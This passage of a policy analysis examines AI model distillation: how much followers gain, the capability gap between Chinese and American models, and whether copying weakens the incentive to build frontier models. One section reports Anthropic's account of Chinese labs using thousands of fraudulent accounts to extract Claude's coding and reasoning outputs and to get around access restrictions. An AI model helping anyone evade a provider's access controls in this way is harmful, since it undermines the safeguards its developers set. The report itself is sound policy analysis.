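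A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3%. A teacher with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training raised it by only 2.8%. Even a teacher less than half the student's size, trained on fewer tokens than the student, raised it by 1.3%.

These gains are modest. A relative increase of 4.3% takes the student from about 40.1% to 41.8%. An ordinary model of the same size reached 41.9% with 80 billion tokens, so the best distillation had about the same effect as training on 1.6 times as much text. This comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which a follower would avoid if somebody else had already paid for it.

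Some abilities are harder to transfer because they depend on how much computing power the teacher uses for each answer. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher is a small Qwen3 model inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model many times and combines the results. The teacher nearly always improved as the number of calls per problem rose from 3 to 85, but a student of the same size, trained on the teacher's results, showed no clear trend.

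Training for longer, adjusting more of the student's parameters and mixing in solutions that the base model had written on its own did not close the gap. A 4-billion-parameter student, used in place of the 1.7-billion-parameter one, outperformed the teacher. A follower may therefore need a bigger model, or a scaffold of its own, to copy what a leader achieves with large teams of agents.

### Epoch AI's estimate

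In April 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI judged that distillation could probably make a follower's computing power go several times further, but not ten times.

Its evidence came from three cases. Models distilled from R1 appeared to need several times less pretraining than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

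None of these cases directly measures how much computing power distillation saves. The gain from R1 varies so much between benchmarks that neither figure is a reliable measure of general ability. Olmo 3's developers made other improvements besides distillation, so the sixfold saving is at best an upper limit. GPT-5-mini shows what a company can do with full access to its own teacher model, and votes on everyday questions may miss differences on difficult ones. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and notes that mini models often do worse on tests of knowledge.

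The low cost of the data is one strong point in the estimate's favour. R1's 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, a dataset of that size would cost about $200,000.

If the leader has G times the follower's computing power and distillation makes the follower's computing power g times as effective, the effective gap is G / g. A tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3 with a threefold gain and to 2 with a fivefold gain. The follower would still be in the position of a company with 30% to 50% of the leader's computing power.

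Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a follower with a fixed budget would need about 27 months to make up a tenfold gap, 14 months for a 3.3-fold gap and 8 months for a twofold gap. Followers' budgets are growing, so the real delays should be shorter.

### When leaders distil their own models

Leaders also distil. If this makes their own computing power go h times further, the effective gap becomes G × h / g.

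| Followers' gain, g | Leaders' gain, h | Effective gap, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, distillation makes everyone's models better or cheaper but leaves followers as far behind as before. Leaders have some advantages when they distill their own models. They can see every probability and all the hidden reasoning, and they can use models they have not released. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so they learned from it throughout training. Epoch AI thinks outsiders would find this much harder to copy through an API.

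Leaders probably gain a lot from distillation in the smaller models they sell. Interconnects attributes much of Claude Sonnet's success, when it outperformed the larger Opus, to careful distillation from Opus within Anthropic. A leader's largest model has no larger teacher, so h should be lower for that model. But h may still be above 1, since Lu and Liu found that weaker teachers helped stronger students, and OpenAI said it had used synthetic data to pretrain GPT-5.

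Distillation should therefore narrow followers' gap with the leaders' largest models the most, provided that followers can use those models. If a leader keeps its largest model private and sells only a student, outsiders have to distill from the student.

### What followers still have to supply

Distillation does not replace pretraining. The models distilled from R1 were good because Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained capable base models. A follower can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from another developer's open-weight model, as Cursor did when it built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but it then depends on another developer to keep releasing new models.

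Followers also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing cost. A teacher's answers cannot replace them. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning improved results on unfamiliar versions of a task by 3.5% to 11%, while training on examples worsened them by up to 79.5%.

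A developer at the AI company Zyphra goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that the outputs of leading models are mostly a convenient starting point for reinforcement learning. A follower that lost access to them could pay human experts for examples, as Western developers do, or have its own model make many attempts and train it on the successful ones.

Before building R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had produced no meaningful improvement. Distillation is therefore harder to replace for a company without a large base model. R1-Zero's pretraining text may also have included other models' writing, since so much of that writing is on the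 internet.

Experiments are another large cost. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, like the leaders, used much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. In theory, a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments. A separate Epoch AI analysis compared the two companies with OpenAI and found that MiniMax's spending fitted this expectation but Z.ai's did not.

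The estimate of a several-fold gain overstates the overall gain if distillation helps with only part of a follower's work. If distillation makes half of the work five times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged, the total cost falls to 60% of what it was, a 1.7-fold gain. A tenfold gap then shrinks to sixfold, rather than the twofold gap that would remain if all the work became five times cheaper.

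Followers still need chips to serve their customers, although with distillation they need fewer, because a small student model needs less compute to run than its teacher.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the target model's abilities roughly limit how capable an imitation model can be. That is a reasonable expectation when a student only copies one teacher, but followers can also improve their models in other ways.

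Adding reinforcement learning after distillation raises the limit considerably. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, covers several models that began as R1's students. On AIME 2024, extra reinforcement learning raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from 28.9% to 43.1%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter student from 55.5% to 69.8%. Skywork-OR1-32B rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, nearly equal to R1's 79.8%. These scores come from a single mathematics contest, so they do not show that the Skywork model matched R1 in general.

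A follower can also learn from several teachers at once. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting values, and averaged their predictions. A single model trained in the ordinary way identified 58.9% of the sounds correctly, while the ten together identified 61.1% and one student trained on their average identified 60.8%. The student was more accurate than a typical single teacher and kept about 86% of the improvement from combining the ten.

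Language-model developers can do something similar by training separate specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for coding, and using them to grade a single student model. VESSL AI, which sells computing services, recommends this over averaging the specialists' parameters, because averaging can be unstable and lose the specialists' skills.

A larger student can also outperform a smaller teacher, as the 4-billion-parameter model did in the scaffold experiment. *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports students that outperformed their teachers too. A teacher's ability is therefore not a strict limit, but outperforming a teacher is much easier than overtaking the company that made it. By the time a follower has collected the data, trained its student and added reinforcement learning, that company may have a better model, and it can use the same methods with more computing power.

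Distilling from several teachers helps most when they have different strengths. If mergers or restrictions on access left followers with only one leading model to learn from, they would lose this advantage and depend more on their own reinforcement learning, where having less computing power hurts them most.

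## Who has distilled whom, and how far followers trail

Few developers say which models they have distilled, particularly when the owner forbids distillation. The evidence consists of a few admissions, some research papers, the records of companies that sell access to their models, and guesses based on how models behave. Some of it shows that distillation happened, but none of it measures how much distillation improved a follower's best model.

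### Admissions and published papers

Developers have little reason to hide distillation from an open-weight model. According to *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its model Inkling itself but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Sequoia contrasts this with GPT and Claude, whose owners prohibit equivalent use. If Kimi K2.5 was distilled from Claude, as Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot suggest, then Inkling was also trained indirectly on Claude's answers.

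Less is on record about American companies distilling one another's closed models. The closest example is Elon Musk's admission about xAI, which OpenAI cited when it planned to cut off Cursor. The OpenAI terms that xAI violated restrict using outputs to develop competing models, but they also cover other matters, so a violation is not necessarily distillation.

Chinese researchers have been fairly open about using American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.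 Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents.

These papers name both teacher and student, so there is no doubt that distillation took place. But they describe small models or small sets of examples, and we can learn little about how Alibaba built Qwen from a university's additions to it. Much of the activity Reuters found had nothing to do with catching up at the frontier. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, though its documents contain no instruction to use American models as teachers.

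### What providers found in their logs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It linked the accounts to the three companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

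All three companies targeted Claude's skill in coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning. In addition, it had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship.

The case against MiniMax is the most complete. Anthropic found the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours, though this is weak evidence by itself because ordinary customers also switch quickly.

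Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a 10 June letter in which Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

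| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | – | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | – | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | – | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | September |
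| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | September |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | September |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's count for two weeks of July was 80 times its total in the February disclosure. DeepSeek may have been using Claude far more by then, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's requests.

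The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. That is enough text to make a difference to a model. Yet 920 of R1's solutions greatly improved one model's results in contest mathematics, so a small, well-chosen set can be more useful than a large one. Anthropic also cannot tell from its logs which answers a company kept or which model it trained on them.

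According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos, the company's best models. The others used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American models' abilities. Mahmood (2026), who quotes the memo, later testified to the same committee. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of developing ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar activity, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own logs.

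The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, followed with a joint advisory on 8 September that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believe these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

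Nobody outside the companies has verified the published counts, as the American policy group SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses and has long argued for limits on chip sales to China, which is a reason to want outside checks. But the detail in its disclosures and similar reports from OpenAI and Google make large-scale distillation very likely.

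### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded in July after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. A spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence, that Chinese models appeared very soon after American ones, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned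 Global Times.

Inkling supports the ministry's point about American companies, but distilling an open-weight model with its owner's permission is different from distilling Claude against Anthropic's terms. The ministry's argument about timing is also only partly persuasive. K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, which left Moonshot little time to build it from Fable's answers. But Moonshot could still have learned from earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's count for Moonshot covers roughly the ten weeks before K3's release.

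### Guessing from a model's behaviour

When a model identifies itself as a rival model, people often suspect distillation. In 2026 some users reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had identified itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* offers two more mundane explanations. Claude's training data may have contained text in which a model called itself Qwen, or a reseller may have claimed to sell access to Claude but sent the requests to Qwen. The same kinds of explanation are also possible when a Chinese model calls itself Claude.

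Similarities inside two models can also be hard to interpret. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had copied parts of Qwen in a version of its Pangu Pro model. Huawei's researchers denied this the next day, and The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes their statement that they had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. The dispute concerned reuse of a model rather than distillation. Both models' weights were available, but outsiders have much less to compare when models are closed.

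### Measuring the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes account of how hard each test is. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D, the expected score is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when C equals D, and k determines how sharply scores rise with capability. If D is 150 and k is 0.1, a model with a capability of 155 should score 62%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from models' scores, so it can place two models on one scale even if their scores come from different tests.

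The gap between the best Chinese and American models has shrunk a great deal since 2023, but not steadily. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind in September 2023. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the gap to about 3 points in January 2025, but by November the gap had widened to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 had 163 points and Kimi K3 had 158.

Points are hard to interpret, so analysts often convert them to months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's current one. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leaders' current best. The forward-looking gap matters more for a capability monopoly because it measures how long only the leaders will have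 an ability, but it requires a forecast.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Preliminary ECI estimates by scaling01 put K3 at 155.5 points, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, and Fable 5 at 160. K3 scored between two American models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so it trailed American models with similar scores by about five months. Lines fitted to the American and Chinese frontiers over a longer period gave a gap of about six months.

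K3 was much closer to the lead on a second index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a backward-looking gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months based on the fitted lines. If the trends continued, Chinese models would take the lead on this index in late 2027 but would never do so on the ECI. The two forecasts differ so much that they are weak evidence about who will be ahead in a few years.

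scaling01 estimated the forward-looking gap by projecting when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched that model on 7 April 2026, and its estimated score was 161 points. On the trend for all Chinese developers, a match would come in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. On Moonshot's own trend, it would come in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so rivals' real delay may be six weeks longer than these figures, which count from the launch.

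These figures describe the summer of 2026. By November OpenRouter's customers were using Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro is an early test of the forecast for Moonshot. The forecast's 90% interval began on 7 November.

### How followers can look closer than they are

K3 trails by five months on one index and six weeks on the other partly because the indexes use different tests. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and these are among Chinese developers' strongest areas. A hypothetical leader might score 80 on everything, while a follower scores 80 on agents and coding but 55 on other tasks. If agents and coding made up 58% of the index, the follower would average 69.5, or 10.5 points behind. If they made up 20%, it would average 60, or 20 points behind.

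Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks has a similar problem. Vision and agent tests make up 24 of them, and none tests long documents, advanced mathematics, or dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Epoch AI separately ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Of the missing tests, those for cybersecurity matter most for judging whether a leader has a capability monopoly.

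Followers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable results, which make up many public tests. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially likely to do well on chosen benchmarks but worse in general. Leaders tune their models to benchmarks too, but a company that needs to show it has caught up has a particularly strong reason to do so.

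The ECI reduces but does not remove the effect of choosing benchmarks by hand. The estimate for K3 relied on results from fewer than a dozen tests, and some of those results came from Moonshot itself. The index also describes a model's ability with a single number, which fits poorly when a model is at the frontier in coding but more than half a year behind in mathematics.

Neither index measures how much computation a model uses to reach an answer. According to scaling01, K3 generally reasoned less efficiently than the American models, so a company with limited chips could run fewer copies of it for the same work. Both indices also leave out models that the leading developers have finished but not released.

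### Whether distillation explains the catch-up

An American official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the September advisory's description of distillation as the "critical core" of Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

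Helen Toner took a position closer to theirs in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board until 2023, said that the evidence of distillation was strong but that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary cause of Chinese developers' progress. Other causes include legitimate research and possibly theft. In 2023 an intruder took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets, mostly about the company's AI chips.

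Companies can also rebuild an invention after seeing that it works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. Several developers similarly produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Knowing that a method works saves a follower many failed experiments, even if it never trains on the leader's model outputs.

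The timing of the catch-up does not fit Washington's explanation well. The agencies trace the campaigns to at least late 2024, but most of the narrowing from 26 points to 3 happened before then. The gap then tripled by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone reporting it, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. Distillation more plausibly explains the narrowing since late 2025, when the reported exchanges and Chinese models' scores were both rising quickly.

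Comparing Chinese developers doesn't show a simple relationship between distillation and improvement either. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges with Claude to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July 2026, but scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai were improving fastest. Anthropic's logs cover only Claude, and Alibaba may not yet have released the models trained most on Claude's outputs.

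K3's strengths match the skills that Moonshot allegedly sought from Claude, particularly coding and tool use, as one would expect if distillation had helped. But Moonshot would probably have concentrated on coding anyway, because it is well suited to reinforcement learning and valuable to customers.

Part of the disagreement is about what "main reason" means. Distillation works much better on a capable base model, so a follower's own engineering and the leader's outputs each make the other more useful. For example, a follower might be 17 months behind with neither, 14 with either one alone, and 5 with both. The first one added saves 3 months and the second saves 9. Washington could therefore credit distillation with most of the gain by counting it second, and Moonshot could do the same for its engineers.

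The best evidence would come from a follower training the same base model twice, with and without the leaders' outputs, using equal computing power and reinforcement learning each time. DeepSeek published such a comparison for the small models it distilled from R1, but no Chinese developer has published one for a flagship model trained with Claude's answers. Investigators could learn much of the same from training records that show which data a company used and how test scores changed when it added the data.

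Losing access to Claude would provide another test. By October 2026 Anthropic had introduced safeguards meant to leave distillers with much less usable data. If distillation from Claude is the main cause of the catch-up, Chinese models should start falling further behind within a few releases, especially in the skills for which they used Claude most. If they keep pace, engineering and other teacher models must matter more. But the United States is also tightening its chip restrictions, so a general slowdown would not show which measure caused it. A slowdown only in the skills taken from Claude would be much more informative.

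### Whether followers have ever led

No Chinese model was ahead of the best American model at any of the dates SCSP compared. The gap was smallest in January 2025, at three points. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has since said that it may be widening.

Chinese developers have led in narrower areas. K3 ranked above every other model, including Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, which tests how well models design web pages. The Commerce Ministry also singled out web programming of this kind as a Chinese success. K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. DeepSeek has invented training and design methods, including a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. It publishes its methods, so the leaders can adopt them.

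Epoch AI considers three ways for a follower to catch up: copying the leaders' methods, distilling their models, and coming up with its own inventions. The first two mostly bring it closer to where the leaders already are, and only the third gives it a real chance of overtaking them. A student model can sometimes beat its teacher with extra training, so K3's success at web design does not rule out help from Claude. But Moonshot must have added something that Claude's answers did not provide.

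## Whether copying weakens the incentive to build frontier models

Anything Moonshot learned from Claude depended on Anthropic having paid to build the model. If competitors can match a new model soon after its release, its developer has less time to charge a high price for it and may decide that the next one is not worth the money. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from an investment without helping to pay for it. OpenAI used the term about DeepSeek in its memo to American lawmakers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

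*How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025), written for the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, describes a trade-off. Free copying pools knowledge from many models, speeds up innovation and lowers prices, but it may also leave developers too little profit to pay for large models. That would also hurt the developers who copy, because they need a capable teacher model to train a student model.

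### Earning back the cost of a model

Suppose, for illustration, that a leading developer spends $15 billion on a model. After running costs, the model earns $2 billion a month while it is ahead and nothing afterwards. A 12-month lead brings in $24 billion, $9 billion more than the model cost. A four-month lead brings in $8 billion, which leaves the developer $7 billion short. The developer breaks even with a lead of seven and a half months.

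In practice, a model still earns something after rivals catch up. If this one earned $500 million a month for another 14 months, even the four-month lead would be just enough.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a lead of about this length. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated what OpenAI earned from all its products during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion, or $500 million a month. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. At that monthly rate, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover that spending.

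The estimate is rough, because research can't be cleanly assigned to a single model and some of what OpenAI learned will have helped with later ones. But Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short lead to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google built with its own enormous resources. If another frontier developer catches up in three months, a follower that could have done so in eight hardly affects the length of the lead.

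Followers may still push prices down more than rival frontier developers do. Two frontier developers with similar models can both charge well above their running costs. Once an equally good open-weight model appears, any company with enough chips can sell it, and the price falls towards the cost of running it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that individual models can be profitable even while their developers report growing losses. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and earns $2 billion the next year, when its developer spends $5 billion on a successor. The model makes a $1 billion profit, but the company loses $3 billion that year. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a commentary on this argument, points out that open-weight competitors threaten it by shortening the time in which developers can charge a high price for a model. GPT-5 did not fit Amodei's pattern, since it earned less than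 half of what OpenAI had spent on research just before its release.

These arguments don't show that developers need permanent protection. In *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, Guan argues that legal uncertainty already discourages frontier research, but that rewards for innovation need not become lasting monopolies. In the example above, the developer needs a lead of seven and a half months, and anything longer is extra profit.

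### Why a close rival can make a leader invest more

The lead-time example leaves out what the developer would earn if it built nothing new. Those earnings matter because followers can copy its old model too. In the illustration below, a new model costs $5 billion.

| Situation | Profit from keeping the old model | Profit from a new model, before its cost | Gain | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
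| No copying | $10 billion | $14 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Followers copy the old model | $2 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Followers quickly copy the new one too | $2 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | No |

A leading developer without close rivals can keep profiting from its old model. If followers copy that model, the leader has to build a better one to stay profitable. But if they copy the new model almost at once, building it is not profitable either.

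Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a similar pattern in British industry, where innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. They followed 311 listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. The pattern held when they used privatisations and other policy changes to isolate the effect of competition on innovation.

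Their explanation assumes an industry of two companies that are either level or one step apart. Level companies innovate to escape competition, because getting ahead brings a large profit and staying level brings little. A company that is behind has less to gain, since catching up only leads to a price war. When competition is weak, companies are mostly level, and more competition leads them to innovate more. When it is intense, one company is usually behind and discouraged from innovating.

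A level company makes innovations at the rate

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h.

π is the profit of a company that is ahead, and Δ is the fraction of that profit a level company gains by getting ahead. Fiercer price competition raises Δ and so raises n₀. The last term, h, is the rate at which a follower catches up by copying alone, and a higher h lowers n₀. The follower adds its own research at the rate

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

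In the model, the frontier advances only when the companies are level and one of them innovates. The average rate of advance is 2n₀k / (2n₀ + k), where k = n₋₁ + h is the follower's total rate of catching up. The table uses π = 0.5 and sets Δ to its highest value, 1.

| Ease of copying, h | Research by each level company, n₀ | Follower's own research, n₋₁ | Rate at which the frontier advances |
|---|---|---|---|
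| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Easier copying makes every company do less research, but a moderate amount of copying makes the frontier advance faster. This is because copying keeps bringing companies level with each other, which is when they have a reason to innovate. Beyond a certain point, the drop in research outweighs this benefit.

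Part of the benefit of copying depends on Aghion and colleagues' assumption that a company one step ahead stops innovating until its rival catches up, because it cannot get two steps ahead. This does not fit AI. Frontier developers keep working on their next models while they lead, so copying does less to prompt them to innovate.

The escape effect should be strongest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are closely matched and can each afford another attempt at the lead. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned working paper about two AI laboratories, also finds that equally matched laboratories have a strong incentive to keep training. When their products are identical, even a small improvement lets one laboratory charge for the difference while the other earns nothing from repeat business. Distillation by a company with no prospect of taking the lead is different, because it makes copying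 easier without adding a serious contender.

We can't place AI on the British curve. Its measure of competition gives a score of 1 to a company that only just covers its costs. OpenAI's third-quarter loss was slightly larger than its revenue, which would give it a score of about 2. But much of that loss is investment in future models, so the score is a poor measure of how hard OpenAI has to compete on price.

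Rivalry can also change what developers spend their money on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Some of any added investment in the race may therefore be diverted from safety.

### Who loses most to a cheap follower

A cheap model that is nearly as good as the best may hurt the third or fourth frontier developer more than the leader. Suppose customers value the leader's model at $100 and two rivals' models at $90 and $80. All models cost the same to run, and a follower sells its model at that cost. Each frontier developer can then charge at most the running cost plus the difference in value between its model and the follower's.

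| Frontier developer | Highest margin if the follower's model is worth $40 | If it is worth $75 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $25 | 58% |
| Second | $50 | $15 | 70% |
| Third | $40 | $5 | 88% |

If each frontier developer needs a $10 margin to pay for its next model, the third has to stop building frontier models. Distillation would then have added one developer just below the frontier and removed one from it. Competition among the three would reduce margins further.

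Meta looks like a good test case because it changed strategy while cheap Chinese models were spreading. It had been known in AI for giving away the weights of its Llama models. By July 2026, it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes as a model for agentic tasks. Meta charged less than a tenth of Anthropic's price for Claude Mythos 5, which is consistent with the idea that cheap models put the most pressure on middle-ranked developers.

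Meta's retreat from open weights was only partial. In August, Mark Zuckerberg called for the US to lower barriers to open models so that American ones could compete better with Chinese ones, released a new open-weight model and promised more (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Three weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Meta announced that anyone could download a model with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

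In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks Muse Spark Open is probably the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had unveiled a much stronger model, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and kept its weights private. Meta probably gave up little by releasing the weaker model, since anyone could already download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert ranks above it. The licence also protects some of Meta's income, because companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in their products.

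Meta may have closed its best models to stop others from copying them, or simply to earn something from a very expensive programme. Either way, it stayed at the frontier. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. There were now more developers near the top. But Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, so its example does not show that a company dependent on revenue from its models could have stayed at the frontier too.

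xAI, which needed SpaceX's money, is closer to that case. But it was also competing with stronger frontier models, so we can't tell how much cheap ones contributed to its troubles. Distillation explains the earlier departures less well. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff ten months before DeepSeek released R1, and Poolside lacked the money for chips.

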